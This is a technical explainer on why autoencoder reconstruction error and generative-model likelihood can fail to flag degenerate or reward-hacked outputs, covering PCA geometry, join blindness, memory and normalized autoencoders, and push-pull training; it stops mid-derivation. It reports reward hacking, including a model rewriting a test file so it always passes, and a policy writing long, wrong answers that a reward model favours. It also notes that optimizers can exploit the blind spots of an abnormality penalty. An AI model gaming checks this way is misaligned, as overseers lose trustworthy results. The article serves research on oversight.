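# Why reconstruction error can miss degenerate and reward-hacked outputs

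## The basic ideas of reconstruction error, likelihood and reward hacking

Anomaly detection is the search for inputs that differ from the ones a system normally receives, such as a fraudulent payment, a cracked part on a production line, or an intrusion in network traffic. Examples of anomalies are usually scarce, and nobody can list in advance all the forms they may take, so many detectors learn from normal data alone. An engineer trains a neural network to compress and restore normal inputs, or to estimate how probable they are, and then treats a poor reconstruction or a low probability as a sign that a new input is abnormal.

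This method assumes that a model trained on normal data handles abnormal data worse. For networks that reconstruct their inputs, this means anomalies should be harder to reconstruct and so produce larger errors (Bouman and Heskes, 2025, *Autoencoders for Anomaly Detection are Unreliable*). For networks that estimate probability, it means unfamiliar data should receive lower likelihood (*EigenScore*, 2025). Engineers still rely on this assumption. For example, the detector in *From Patterns to Threats* (2026), which monitors computer-controlled physical systems, was trained on 1,130,950 observations labelled normal and is expected to produce large errors during attacks. But Yamaç, Mustu and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Unsupervised Learning Succeed or Fail?*, call the assumption "not generally reliable", because networks that reconstruct their inputs may also reconstruct anomalies they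 have never seen.

The assumption now matters for language models too. Developers tune them against a model trained to score quality, and this tuning can produce outputs that score well but are useless to users. One proposed safeguard lowers the score of any output that looks abnormal, as measured by the same kinds of error that anomaly detectors use.

An input is in-distribution if it comes from the same distribution as a model's training data, and out-of-distribution if it comes from a different one.

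### How the models are trained and what they measure

An autoencoder consists of two networks. The encoder turns an input $x$ into a short list of numbers, the code, and the decoder tries to rebuild the input from the code alone. Michelucci (2022), in *An Introduction to Autoencoders*, uses images of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, which the encoder squeezes into as few as 8 or 16 numbers. Training adjusts both networks to minimize the average reconstruction error, the distance between an input and the model's attempt to reproduce it. For an input with $n$ components and a reconstruction $\hat{x}$, the usual choice is the mean squared error:

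$$e(x) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}(x_j - \hat{x}_j)^2$$

The short code, or bottleneck, is meant to stop the autoencoder from copying whatever it receives, because it would then reconstruct anomalies as accurately as normal inputs. But even with a bottleneck, the training loss includes only normal inputs, so it doesn't directly raise the error on other inputs. Low error on normal data therefore doesn't guarantee a good detector, as *Wasserstein normalized autoencoder for anomaly detection* (2025) states explicitly.

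A plain autoencoder yields an error and no probability. The variational autoencoder, or VAE, adds one. Its encoder produces a distribution $q(z \mid x)$ over possible codes $z$ instead of a single code, and its decoder defines a distribution $p(x \mid z)$ over inputs given a code. The codes themselves follow a simple prior distribution $p(z)$, usually a standard Gaussian. Together the prior and the decoder assign every input a likelihood $p(x)$, the probability or probability density that the model gives to that input. Computing it exactly would mean integrating over all codes, which is infeasible, so training maximizes a lower bound on its logarithm, the evidence lower bound:

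$$\log p(x) \;\geq\; \mathbb{E}_{q(z\mid x)}\big[\log p(x\mid z)\big] - D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z\mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another and is zero only when they are the same. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) shows that, with a Gaussian decoder of fixed variance $\sigma^2$, the expectation in the bound becomes the negative squared reconstruction error divided by $2\sigma^2$, plus a constant. The VAE's score is thus a reconstruction error plus a penalty for codes that deviate from the prior. *An Introduction to Variational Autoencoders* (2019) shows that the gap between the bound and the true log-likelihood equals the divergence between the encoder's distribution and the exact distribution of codes given the input. This gap can vary between inputs, so ranking inputs by the bound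 may not give the same order as ranking them by likelihood.

A normalizing flow gives the likelihood exactly. It learns an invertible, differentiable function $f$ that turns random noise $z$ from a simple distribution $p_Z$ into data of the same dimension. Running $f$ backwards recovers the noise behind any input, and the change-of-variables formula gives the input's density:

$$\log p(x) = \log p_Z\big(f^{-1}(x)\big) + \log\left|\det \frac{\partial f^{-1}(x)}{\partial x}\right|$$

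*Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference* (Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues, 2019) explains the determinant as a change of volume. The density falls where $f$ stretches a small region of noise over a larger region of data, because the same probability covers more space, and it rises where $f$ squeezes the region. Training finds the $f$ that maximizes the average log-likelihood of the training data. Reconstruction error is useless for a flow because an invertible function maps every input, normal or not, to noise and back without loss.

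Language models also give exact likelihoods, in a simpler way. They are autoregressive, meaning they predict a text one token (a word or fragment of a word) at a time. The probability of the whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it.

A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a computer takes a clean input $x$, mixes it with Gaussian noise $\epsilon$ to get $x_t = \alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon$, and adjusts a network $D$ so that its output $D(x_t, t)$ comes as close as possible to $x$. The coefficients $\alpha_t$ and $\beta_t$ set the mixture, from almost clean to almost pure noise. Engineers often train the network to predict the noise instead of the clean input, which is equivalent. To turn the denoiser into a detector, Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic (2026), in *DUO*, write the score of a test input as its average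 error over noise levels and random draws of noise:

$$s(x) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\Big[\|D(\alpha_t x + \beta_t \epsilon,\, t) - x\|^2\Big]$$

In a diffusion model, noise plays the same role as the bottleneck in an autoencoder, removing detail that the network must restore from what it has learned. The best possible denoiser returns the average of all the clean inputs that could have produced the noisy one, weighted by how probable each is under the training distribution. A low reconstruction error therefore means that the input was easy to denoise, but Javid and colleagues caution that such an input may still lie outside the training distribution. Like VAE training, diffusion training also maximizes a lower bound on the log-likelihood, so the same model can provide either a reconstruction error or a likelihood score.

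Prediction error, the distance between a target and a second network's prediction of it, is similar to these errors. The target can be something other than the input, such as a hidden state, the list of numbers that a language model computes internally while it processes a text. As before, if the second network learned its task on ordinary texts, a large error suggests that the text is unusual.

### From a score to a decision

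To turn any of these quantities into a detector, an engineer defines a score $s(x)$ whose high values indicate an abnormal input, using either the error itself or the negative log-likelihood $-\log p(x)$, and flags an input when $s(x)$ exceeds a threshold $\tau$. Without examples of anomalies, the engineer has to set the threshold from normal data. The method in *Beyond Penalization* (2026), built for systems that learn to act from recorded behaviour, sets it at a chosen percentile of the reconstruction errors on the training data. A threshold at the 95th percentile will flag roughly one in twenty new normal inputs, but the engineer can't tell from normal data how many anomalies it will catch.

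A detector can flag a normal input (a false positive) or pass an abnormal one (a false negative), and a higher threshold trades fewer errors of the former kind for more of the latter. To compare scores without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of anomalies flagged against the share of normal inputs flagged as the threshold moves. As Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, explain, this area equals the probability that the score ranks a random out-of-distribution input above a random in-distribution one:

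$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Pr\big[s(x_{\mathrm{ood}}) > s(x_{\mathrm{id}})\big]$$

Ties count as half. A value of 1 means that every anomaly scores higher than every normal input, and 0.5 is what random guessing would give. Below 0.5, anomalies tend to score lower than normal inputs. At 0.3, for example, the anomaly scores lower in seven out of ten pairs.

Paplhám and colleagues also give the best possible score, the ratio $p_{\mathrm{ood}}(x)/p_{\mathrm{id}}(x)$ of the two densities. A detector trained only on normal data can estimate only the denominator. That is enough only if anomalies are equally likely to appear anywhere, because $p_{\mathrm{ood}}$ is then constant and ranking inputs by low $p_{\mathrm{id}}$ is optimal. Some well-known detectors make this assumption, mostly without stating it, according to *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (2020). The assumption is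 a reasonable default when faults arise by accident, but much less reasonable for the outputs of a system under optimization, which concentrate wherever the reward is high.

### Reward models and reward hacking

A language model can answer the same prompt in many ways, and the qualities that people want in an answer rarely reduce to a formula. Developers therefore collect comparisons. For a prompt $c$, annotators read two responses and mark the better one, $y_w$, over the worse one, $y_l$. A reward model is a network trained on such preference pairs to give any response a single number $r(c, y)$. The training borrows a model of paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, in which the probability of a preference depends on the difference between two scores:

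$$\Pr(y_w \succ y_l \mid c) = \sigma\big(r(c,y_w) - r(c,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(d) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-d}}$$

The Bradley–Terry loss is the average negative logarithm of this probability over the annotators' choices:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(c,y_w) - r(c,y_l)\big)\Big]$$

If the two responses have equal scores, the predicted probability is 0.5 and the pair contributes a loss of 0.69. If the preferred response leads by two points, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. If it trails by two points, the loss is 2.13. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so the absolute level of a reward has no meaning by itself. The reward model is trained only on the kinds of response that annotators compared. It extrapolates to all others, much as an autoencoder does on inputs outside its training data.

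Developers use the finished reward model in two main ways. In best-of-N, a language model generates N responses to a prompt, and the user receives the one the reward model scores highest. This leaves the language model's weights unchanged, and increasing N selects more strongly for a high score. In reinforcement learning, the language model, called the policy, generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's weights over many rounds to make high-scoring responses more probable. Developers usually add a KL penalty, which grows as the policy's output distribution moves away from that of a reference model, although some bad outputs incur little penalty.

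Either way, the search optimizes the proxy reward, the score the reward model gives, while the developers care about the true reward, the quality that score is meant to measure. Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward in ways that lower the true reward or leave it unchanged. *Countdown-Code* (2026) gives a simple example in which both rewards are 0 or 1. A model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing code, and a test file checks the answer. If the model rewrites the test file so that it always reports success, the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. Learned reward models can be exploited in subtler ways. *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025) points out that a reward model can pick up on features that merely accompany good answers, such as length or style. A policy can then raise its score by writing longer answers that are no better.

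Formal definitions of reward hacking differ in strictness. Skalse and colleagues, as cited in *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), call a proxy unhackable if raising its expected value can never lower the expected true reward. This standard is demanding because a single harmful trade-off violates it. Laidlaw and colleagues, as cited in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025), use a less strict definition. They consider only proxies that correlate with the true reward under a reference policy, and call such a proxy hackable if the policy that maximizes it earns a lower true reward than the reference policy. This second definition suits practical work on penalties, where the question is whether optimization left the model worse than it was at the start.

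### Three kinds of bad output

Different kinds of abnormal data may get very different normality scores. Michelucci's example is an input unlike the training data, a picture of a shoe among handwritten digits. An autoencoder trained on digits has learned to encode strokes and loops, so it will probably reconstruct the shoe badly. The assumption that abnormal data reconstructs badly is most plausible for inputs like this, which anomaly detectors are designed to catch.

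A degenerate output has collapsed into something trivial, such as a blank image or the same sentence repeated until a language model runs out of space. Such outputs are useless and may be rare in the training data or absent from it, but they are also extremely simple. A few numbers can describe a blank image, so it can pass through a bottleneck almost intact. After several repetitions of a sentence, the next one is easy to predict. Reconstruction error may therefore be low and likelihood high, regardless of the output's quality.

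Reward-hacked outputs can also be fluent. Suppose a reward model has come to favour long, confident answers, and a policy responds to a medical question with six well-organized paragraphs that are wrong. Each sentence resembles sentences in the training data, and a score based on resemblance does not directly measure whether the response is true. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* describes a similar difficulty with images. A dog whose fur has the texture and colour of a cat's can be closer to that cat, pixel by pixel, than a cat of another breed is. Detecting such anomalies requires features that capture meaning. Whether a language model's hidden states capture enough meaning to expose a gamed answer has to be tested.

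### The penalized reward

The safeguard itself has a simple general form. Let $a(c,y)$ be an abnormality score for a response, such as a reconstruction or prediction error, and let $\lambda \geq 0$ set its weight. The optimizer then maximizes

$$r_{\mathrm{pen}}(c,y) = r(c,y) - \lambda\, a(c,y)$$

in place of the proxy reward alone. The penalty makes no distinction between strange and bad, so an excellent answer of an unusual kind loses points along with the nonsense, and a large $\lambda$ pushes the model towards conventional responses.

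What the penalty does to a bad output depends on a comparison. Take a bad response $y_b$ whose proxy reward exceeds that of a good response $y_g$ by $\Delta r > 0$, and write $\Delta a = a(c,y_b) - a(c,y_g)$ for the difference in abnormality. The bad response keeps its lead whenever

$$\Delta r - \lambda\,\Delta a > 0$$

If the bad response looks more abnormal, $\Delta a$ is positive, and any $\lambda$ above $\Delta r / \Delta a$ reverses the order, as the penalty is meant to do. If a gamed answer looks just as normal as the good one, $\Delta a = 0$ and changing $\lambda$ does not affect their order. Such an answer lies in the score's blind spot, the set of unacceptable outputs that receive normal scores. For a degenerate output, $\Delta a$ may even be negative, because repetition can be easier to reconstruct or predict than good prose, so increasing $\lambda$ would widen the bad response's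 lead.

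## What an autoencoder can reproduce outside its training data

An autoencoder can output only what its decoder can produce, a set called its learned range. An input is at least as far from its reconstruction as it is from the nearest point in the range, so an input far from the range always has a large error. An input in the range has no error if the encoder finds the code that the decoder turns back into that input. Training brings the range closer to the normal data but doesn't determine where else it goes. Whether a detector catches an anomaly therefore depends largely on whether the range happens to pass near it.

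### Zero error far from the data

Principal component analysis, or PCA, is the simplest case, because its range is flat and the error is easy to work out by hand. PCA finds the $d$ perpendicular directions along which the training data, centred on zero, vary most. Let the columns of a matrix $V$ be unit vectors in these directions. The encoder turns an input $x$, written as a row, into the code $xV$, and the decoder multiplies the code by $V^T$:

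$$\hat{x} = xVV^T$$

The learned range consists of all vectors $a = cV^T$, where $c$ can be any list of $d$ numbers. Since the columns of $V$ are perpendicular unit vectors, $V^TV$ is the identity matrix, and so

$$\hat{a} = aVV^T = cV^TVV^T = cV^T = a$$

The error is zero for every $c$. A finite training set lies within some fixed distance of the origin, so scaling up a nonzero $c$ can move $a$ as far as one likes from all the data without increasing the error. Bouman and Heskes, who build on a 1988 analysis by Hervé Bourlard and Yves Kamp, point out that the proof holds even when the training data contains no anomalies. Cleaning the data more carefully therefore does not help.

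Suppose the training points lie on the line through (1,1), between (−1,−1) and (1,1). PCA with a single direction gives

$$VV^T = \frac{1}{2}\begin{pmatrix}1 & 1\\ 1 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

which replaces both coordinates with their average. The input (100,100) comes back unchanged, although the nearest training point is at least 140 units away. The input (1,0) becomes (0.5,0.5), at a squared distance of 0.5, although it started close to the data. A detector based on reconstruction error would flag (1,0) and rank (100,100) as perfectly normal.

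A linear autoencoder, whose layers only multiply by matrices, has the same limitation. At its lowest training loss, the encoder matrix is $VC$ for some invertible matrix $C$, and the decoder matrix is $C^{-1}V^T$. Their product is again $VV^T$, because $C$ and $C^{-1}$ cancel.

Most practical autoencoders are nonlinear and use ReLU units, which keep positive numbers and replace negative ones with zero. On data along (1,1), the simplest ReLU autoencoder has a bias large enough to keep its unit active on every training point. The network is then linear on the data and further out in the direction that keeps the unit active, so (100,100) again has zero error. In the opposite direction, the unit eventually switches off and the reconstruction fails. For larger networks, Bouman and Heskes offer an intuition but no proof. Beyond the edge of the data, few units are active and units stop switching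 on or off, so the network can continue outwards as a single linear map. If the encoder and decoder don't match exactly there, the error grows with distance.

Their small experiments are consistent with this. After training on 100 points from a two-dimensional Gaussian, a ReLU autoencoder with a one-number code reconstructed a region well outside the data almost perfectly, with lower errors than in much of the area the data occupied. With sigmoid units, which level off for large inputs, the range of outputs ended near the last data points. But deep networks of sigmoid units are hard to train because the gradients shrink from layer to layer.

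### A search on handwritten digits

Bouman and Heskes then looked for the failure in a convolutional autoencoder, the usual type for images. They used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, with 4, 5 and 7 as the normal data. They limited the code to two numbers so that they could search it exhaustively. They decoded each code on a grid into an image, passed that image through the autoencoder, and measured the error. Every image they tested was therefore one the decoder could produce.

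An image near the code (−4.2, −5.2), outside the region that the training digits occupied, had an error of 0.014. The lowest error on any normal image was 8.47, about 600 times as much. (Pixel values run from 0 to 1, so these errors can't be averages over pixels and are probably sums.) The image shares some features with the training digits but doesn't resemble any of them. No threshold on the error can flag it without also flagging every normal image.

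The failure occurred only in some runs, depending on the random seed and the choice of digits. Regions of low error sometimes vanished after one pass through the training data and came back after the next. One such region contained only an unusually slanted 1, which a user would want the detector to accept. The experiment shows that anomalous images with low error can exist and that a deliberate search can find them, but not how often a working detector would encounter one by accident. Tests on normal data alone would not reveal them. For codes too long to search on a grid, Bouman and Heskes suggest following gradients through the code space. An optimizer that increases a reward while staying within the decoder's possible outputs could unintentionally find such images in much the same way.

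### Between the clusters

Low errors also occur in the gaps between groups of normal data. In *Autoencoding Under Normalization Constraints*, Yoon, Noh and Park (2021) trained an autoencoder on eight separate clusters of points in a plane and found that it reconstructed points between the clusters well. When Bouman and Heskes used only the digits 0 and 1 as normal data, their search found a mixture of the two. Its error was 0.022, while the lowest error on real digits was 1.61.

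An autoencoder can also reproduce ordinary images of a kind missing from its training data. Yoon and colleagues held out each MNIST digit in turn, trained an autoencoder on the other nine, and used reconstruction error to detect the missing digit. The AUROC averaged 0.677. It was 0.537 with 9 held out and only 0.131 with 1 held out, which means the 1s usually had lower errors than the digits used in training. Yoon and colleagues suggest that the network assembles the missing digit from parts of the others, since a 4 laid over a 7 looks much like a 9.

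A competing explanation is that the network has learned to copy whatever it receives, a fault known as the "identical shortcut". Cai, Chen and Cheng (2024) reject this explanation in *Rethinking Autoencoders for Medical Anomaly Detection from A Theoretical Perspective*. Their network's bottleneck takes in $D$ numbers, reduces them to $d$, and outputs $D$. To copy every possible input to the bottleneck, two weight matrices would need to have the $D \times D$ identity as their product. This gives $D^2$ equations in $2Dd$ unknown weights, from which they conclude that copying is impossible when $d < D/2$. A shorter argument gives the stronger result that exact copying is impossible whenever $d < D$, because the product has rank at most $d$ while the identity has rank $D$.

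Bouman and Heskes accept this point, and their digit search supports it, because the failure occurred even with a two-number code, which is far too small to copy images. A detector can therefore fail even when its autoencoder cannot copy every input. The MNIST autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues could not reconstruct a picture of a shirt, yet it reproduced all-black images and characters from other alphabets. Copying every input becomes a danger when the code is large enough to hold the whole input. When Yoon and colleagues used a three-number code for two-dimensional points, their autoencoder came close to returning every input unchanged.

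### The union and the join

If copying is not the cause, the shape of the range must be. In September 2026 Yamaç and colleagues gave a geometric account of how it goes wrong. Suppose that normal data come in several kinds, and that each kind fills a flat subspace $S_i$, at least approximately and near a given point. The union $U$ of these subspaces contains every normal input. The join $V_J$ is the smallest single subspace that contains the union, so it also includes all sums of normal inputs of different kinds. The meet $W$ contains only what all the kinds have in common. Each set contains the one before it, $W \subseteq U \subseteq V_J$, and a larger set is never farther from a given point:

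$$\mathrm{dist}(x, V_J) \;\leq\; \mathrm{dist}(x, U) \;\leq\; \mathrm{dist}(x, W)$$

The two axes of a plane make a simple example. Imagine a machine with two valves, only one of which is ever open in normal operation. Its normal readings have the form $(t,0)$ or $(0,t)$, so the union is the two axes and the join is the whole plane. Take a linear map $P$ that preserves both axes. Then

$$P(5,5) = P(5,0) + P(0,5) = (5,0) + (0,5) = (5,5)$$

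The reading (5,5), with both valves open, has zero reconstruction error, although it is 5 units from the nearest normal reading. Yamaç and colleagues call this failure join blindness. They prove more generally that if the range of a linear autoencoder contains the union, it also contains the join.

A nonlinear map can avoid this. For example, a map that keeps the larger coordinate and sets the other to zero leaves points on both axes unchanged but turns (5,5) into (5,0), a squared distance of 25. Yamaç and colleagues also show that, among all ranges that contain the normal data, the union itself is as far as possible from every anomaly, because adding points to the range can only bring it closer to some anomalies. In a toy test with two normal subspaces, a ReLU autoencoder that approximated the union had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.456 for a linear autoencoder whose range was the join.

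These results are about distance to the range, which equals the reconstruction error only if the network maps each input to the nearest point in the range, and real autoencoders need not do this. The account also explains gaps between clusters better than it explains extrapolation. In the earlier example, the normal data lie on one line, so the union and the join are both that line, which contains (100,100). If the subspaces extend without limit, that anomaly has zero distance to the range and goes undetected, even when the range matches the union exactly. Yamaç and colleagues intend the subspaces as local approximations to curved shapes, but then another part of the method has to establish where the normal data end.

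### When the code is too small

A smaller code narrows the range of data an autoencoder can reproduce, but it can also remove normal variation. Suppose normal data come in three equally common kinds. All three vary along one shared direction with variance 1, and each also varies along a private direction, perpendicular to the others, with variance 2. Across the whole data set, the variance along each private direction is only 2/3, because two thirds of the data don't vary along it. A linear autoencoder with a one-number code keeps only the shared direction, which has the largest overall variance, and loses everything that distinguishes the three kinds.

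More generally, Yamaç and colleagues prove that with $M$ such kinds, shared variance $\sigma_W^2$ and private variance $\sigma_C^2$, a linear autoencoder keeps the shared directions first whenever

$$\sigma_W^2 > \frac{\sigma_C^2}{M}$$

They call this meet preference. Normal inputs then have large errors, and how badly detection suffers depends on what the anomalies look like.

Cai and colleagues tested different code sizes on medical scans and found that accuracy fell when the code was too small or too large. The table gives the AUROC for detecting lung opacities in chest X-rays and tumours in brain MRI scans.

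| Numbers in the code | Chest X-rays | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.605 | 0.865 |
| 32 | 0.628 | 0.871 |
| 16 | 0.675 | 0.859 |
| 4 | 0.729 | 0.708 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.366 |

The best code had 4 numbers for X-rays and 32 for MRI scans, a difference Cai and colleagues attribute to the greater variety among healthy MRI images. With a single number, the MRI detector tended to rate scans with tumours as less abnormal than healthy ones. An autoencoder with a well-chosen code size did at least as well as the more elaborate designs they tested on nearly every measure of detecting abnormal images. But they chose the size using results on labelled anomalies, which they acknowledge is a shortcoming.

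The same network can also have both failures. When Yamaç and colleagues reproduced the autoencoder for the digits 4, 5 and 7 and lengthened its code from two numbers to nine, the AUROC rose from 0.866 to 0.893. The two-number code had been too small to represent the real digits well, even though the network could still output false ones.

### Memory modules and normalized autoencoders

Code size is a crude control, so several methods try to exclude abnormal outputs more directly. The memory-augmented autoencoder, or MemAE, of Gong, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Memorizing Normality to Detect Anomaly*, stores a set of $N$ vectors $m_1, \dots, m_N$ that training shapes into typical codes of normal data. The decoder never receives the encoder's code directly. MemAE compares that code with each stored vector, converts the similarities into weights $w_i$ that add up to one, and decodes the mixture

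$$\hat{z} = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i m_i$$

After training on images of the digit 5, MemAE turns a 9 into a 5 of similar shape, which produces a large reconstruction error. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture of many stored vectors could still rebuild some anomalies, so MemAE sets mixing weights below a threshold to zero and rescales the rest.

In tests with one class of image as normal and the others as anomalies, MemAE raised the AUROC over a plain autoencoder from 0.962 to 0.975 on MNIST and from 0.571 to 0.609 on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. On surveillance video, it raised the AUROC from 0.917 to 0.941 and took an extra 0.0004 seconds per frame. MemAE did not reliably improve results on other data. When Cai and colleagues tested it on another set of brain scans, it scored 0.639, against 0.826 for a plain autoencoder with the same code size. A limited store of patterns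 can also make normal inputs harder to reconstruct, and Bouman and Heskes consider this and the extra complexity of training serious drawbacks.

The normalized autoencoder of Yoon and colleagues has no store of patterns. Instead it raises the error wherever the error is low without good reason. It treats the reconstruction error $e(x)$ as if it defined a probability density,

$$p(x) = \frac{1}{\Omega}\exp\!\big(-e(x)/T\big), \qquad \Omega = \int \exp\!\big(-e(x)/T\big)\,dx$$

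where $T$ is a constant and $\Omega$ makes the total probability equal one. Training maximizes the likelihood of the normal data. If $\theta$ stands for the network's weights, the gradient of the loss is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim \text{data}}\big[\nabla_\theta\, e(x)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{T}\,\mathbb{E}_{x'\sim p}\big[\nabla_\theta\, e(x')\big]$$

Gradient descent on this loss lowers the error on normal data and raises it on samples $x'$ drawn from the model's own density. An anomaly that the network reconstructs well has a high density under the model, so it should appear among the samples, and training then raises its reconstruction error.

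This method raised the average AUROC from 0.677 to 0.955 on the test with one digit held out. It raised the AUROC from 0.175 to 0.920 when CIFAR-10 photographs were the normal data and house numbers from street photographs (the SVHN data set) were the anomalies. For plain grey images, the simplest kind of degenerate input, the AUROC rose from 0.006 to 0.963. However, each training step requires a new round of sampling, and on images the method worked well only after ordinary autoencoder training.

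The result also depends on how the samples are found. Yoon and colleagues start their search on the learned range, where low errors are most likely. Two standard samplers, one starting from the training data and the other mostly from earlier samples, gave an average AUROC of only 0.679 and 0.682 on the digit test, practically the same as without the method. A search that starts at the training data and takes few steps never reaches a distant region of low error, so training does not raise the error there.

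### Distance in the code space

The point (100,100) had zero error in the PCA example, but its code is about 141, while the training codes lie between −1.41 and 1.41. A detector could therefore check the code as well as the reconstruction. Bouman and Heskes describe a 2018 proposal by Taylor Denouden and colleagues that does this with the Mahalanobis distance,

$$D_M(z) = \sqrt{(z-\mu)^T\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(z-\mu)}$$

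where $z$ is the code as a column vector, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the training codes. It measures how far a code is from the average, relative to how much the training codes vary in that direction.

This catches extrapolation but not necessarily interpolation. In the example of the two axes, suppose the normal data spread evenly from −10 to 10 along each axis and the code is the input itself. The mean is then zero and the variance is the same in every direction, so the Mahalanobis distance is proportional to the ordinary distance from the origin. The anomaly (5,5) is 7.1 units from the origin and the normal point (10,0) is 10, so the anomaly looks more typical. Bouman and Heskes also doubt that distances or densities in the code space always work, because anomalies can have codes close to those of normal data.

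A simpler version, called TOLL, adds the length of the code to both the training loss and the anomaly score. Yamaç and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.984 for TOLL on MNIST, against 0.947 for a plain autoencoder of the same design. On CIFAR-10 the gain was much smaller, from 0.690 to 0.696.

### Push-pull training

Yamaç and colleagues propose to narrow the range by training on deliberately damaged normal inputs. Take a normal input $x$, alter it to get $\tilde{x}$, and let $\hat{x}$ be the autoencoder's reconstruction of $\tilde{x}$. With a distance $d$ and $\delta = d(\tilde{x}, x)$ for the size of the alteration, the push-pull loss is

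$$\mathcal{L}_{PP} = d(\hat{x}, x) + \max\big(0,\; \alpha\delta - d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x})\big)$$

The first term penalizes distance between the reconstruction and the clean input. The second penalizes a reconstruction that is less than $\alpha\delta$ from the altered input. For example, if $x = (5,0)$, $\tilde{x} = (5,2)$ and $\alpha = 1$, then $\delta = 2$. A network that copies the altered input has a loss of $2 + 2 = 4$, and one that returns $(5,0)$ has a loss of zero. Training adds this loss to the ordinary reconstruction error on clean inputs. With $\alpha = 0$, only the first term remains, and the network becomes a denoising autoencoder, whose task resembles that of a diffusion model.

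When one class was treated as normal, push-pull training raised the AUROC from 0.947 to 0.994 on MNIST and from 0.690 to 0.713 on CIFAR-10. The pull alone reached 0.985 on MNIST, so most of that gain came from denoising. On CIFAR-10 the pull alone reached only 0.693, so most of the gain came from the push. Yamaç and colleagues kept the version of each network that scored best on a validation set that included anomalies, so the method relies on known anomalies slightly more than its training data suggest.

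The largest improvements came in a test on damaged photographs. The average AUROC across 16 settings with noise, blur, rain and underwater haze rose from 0.504 to 0.929. The training alterations did not include rain or haze, which suggests that the narrowing can extend beyond the examples used. But the clean images for the rain and haze tests came from a separate, very high-resolution collection, and the detector may have responded partly to that difference.

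The training also made normal images harder to reconstruct. On one set of clean video frames, the signal-to-noise ratio of the reconstructions fell from 63.0 to 43.4 decibels, a roughly 90-fold increase in squared error. For the mildest blur, the AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.61.

Yamaç and colleagues also trained a second autoencoder on the codes of the first, using the same push-pull loss, to remove abnormal directions that remained after the first stage. With 4, 5 and 7 as normal digits, the image error flagged only 12% of 1s, while the second autoencoder's error flagged 58%. However, 87% of 9s were flagged by neither. Both scores are based on distances between pixels, so an image close to the normal digits in pixel distance is hard to separate from them, however well the range fits.

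The guarantee that comes with the method is limited as well. If the push term is at most $\varepsilon$ for an altered input $\tilde{x}$, then

$$d(\hat{x}, \tilde{x}) \;\geq\; \alpha\delta - \varepsilon$$

so the reconstruction error at $\tilde{x}$ can't be small. This holds only for the altered inputs that training actually sampled, and Yamaç and colleagues state that suppressing join blindness everywhere would require sampling the whole region between the union and the join. If every alteration in the valve example is shorter than 2 units, training never produces an input near (5,5), and the network remains free to copy it. An optimizer in search of high reward has no reason to stay within 2 units of the axes.

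## Why generative models give simple images high likelihood

*Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) found that models trained on one collection of images often assign higher likelihood to a different, simpler collection. This happens despite a constraint that seems to make likelihood harder to exploit than reconstruction error. A probability density must integrate to one, so a model that raises it in one region must lower it in another, whereas an autoencoder can reproduce many kinds of abnormal input at once.

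### House numbers under a model of photographs

Nalisnick and colleagues trained three types of model on CIFAR-10, a set of photographs of common objects such as dogs, horses and trucks. The models were a normalizing flow (Glow), a VAE, and PixelCNN, an autoregressive model that predicts an image pixel by pixel. All three assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers in SVHN than to CIFAR-10. The same thing happened when they trained on FashionMNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing, and tested on MNIST digits.

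The table gives Glow's results in bits per dimension, which is $-\log_2 p(x)$ divided by the number of values in the image. Lower numbers mean higher likelihood.

| Training data | Test data | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 (unseen images) | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 2.389 |
| FashionMNIST | FashionMNIST (unseen images) | 2.958 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 1.833 |

The average house-number image from SVHN has a log-likelihood about 3,300 bits higher than the average CIFAR-10 photograph. That is just over one bit for each of the image's 3,072 dimensions (32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each). The whole distribution of SVHN scores is shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few extreme images don't account for the gap.

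The effect disappears when the datasets are swapped, since a Glow model trained on SVHN does not give CIFAR-10 images higher likelihood than SVHN images. *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim and Yoon, 2026) tested both directions with another flow model and reported an AUROC of 0.026 with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and 0.997 with SVHN.

Nalisnick and colleagues found that the gap was present throughout training, so stopping earlier would not have helped. Averaging the likelihoods of five separately trained flows left it almost unchanged. They then compared the two terms of the change-of-variables formula. The noise behind the house numbers was slightly less probable than the noise behind the photographs, but the volume term outweighed this difference. However, the house numbers still had higher likelihood under a version of Glow whose volume term was the same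 for every input.

### Narrow data inside a broad distribution

Their own explanation starts from the variance of the data, and a Gaussian example is enough to show how it works. Suppose a model has learned the distribution $N(0,4)$, with mean 0 and variance 4, and that this is exactly the distribution of its training data. Its log density is

$$\log p(x) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(8\pi) - \frac{x^2}{8}$$

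For any data with mean 0 and variance $v$, the average of $x^2$ is $v$, so the average log-likelihood is

$$\mathbb{E}[\log p(x)] = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log(8\pi) - \frac{v}{8}$$

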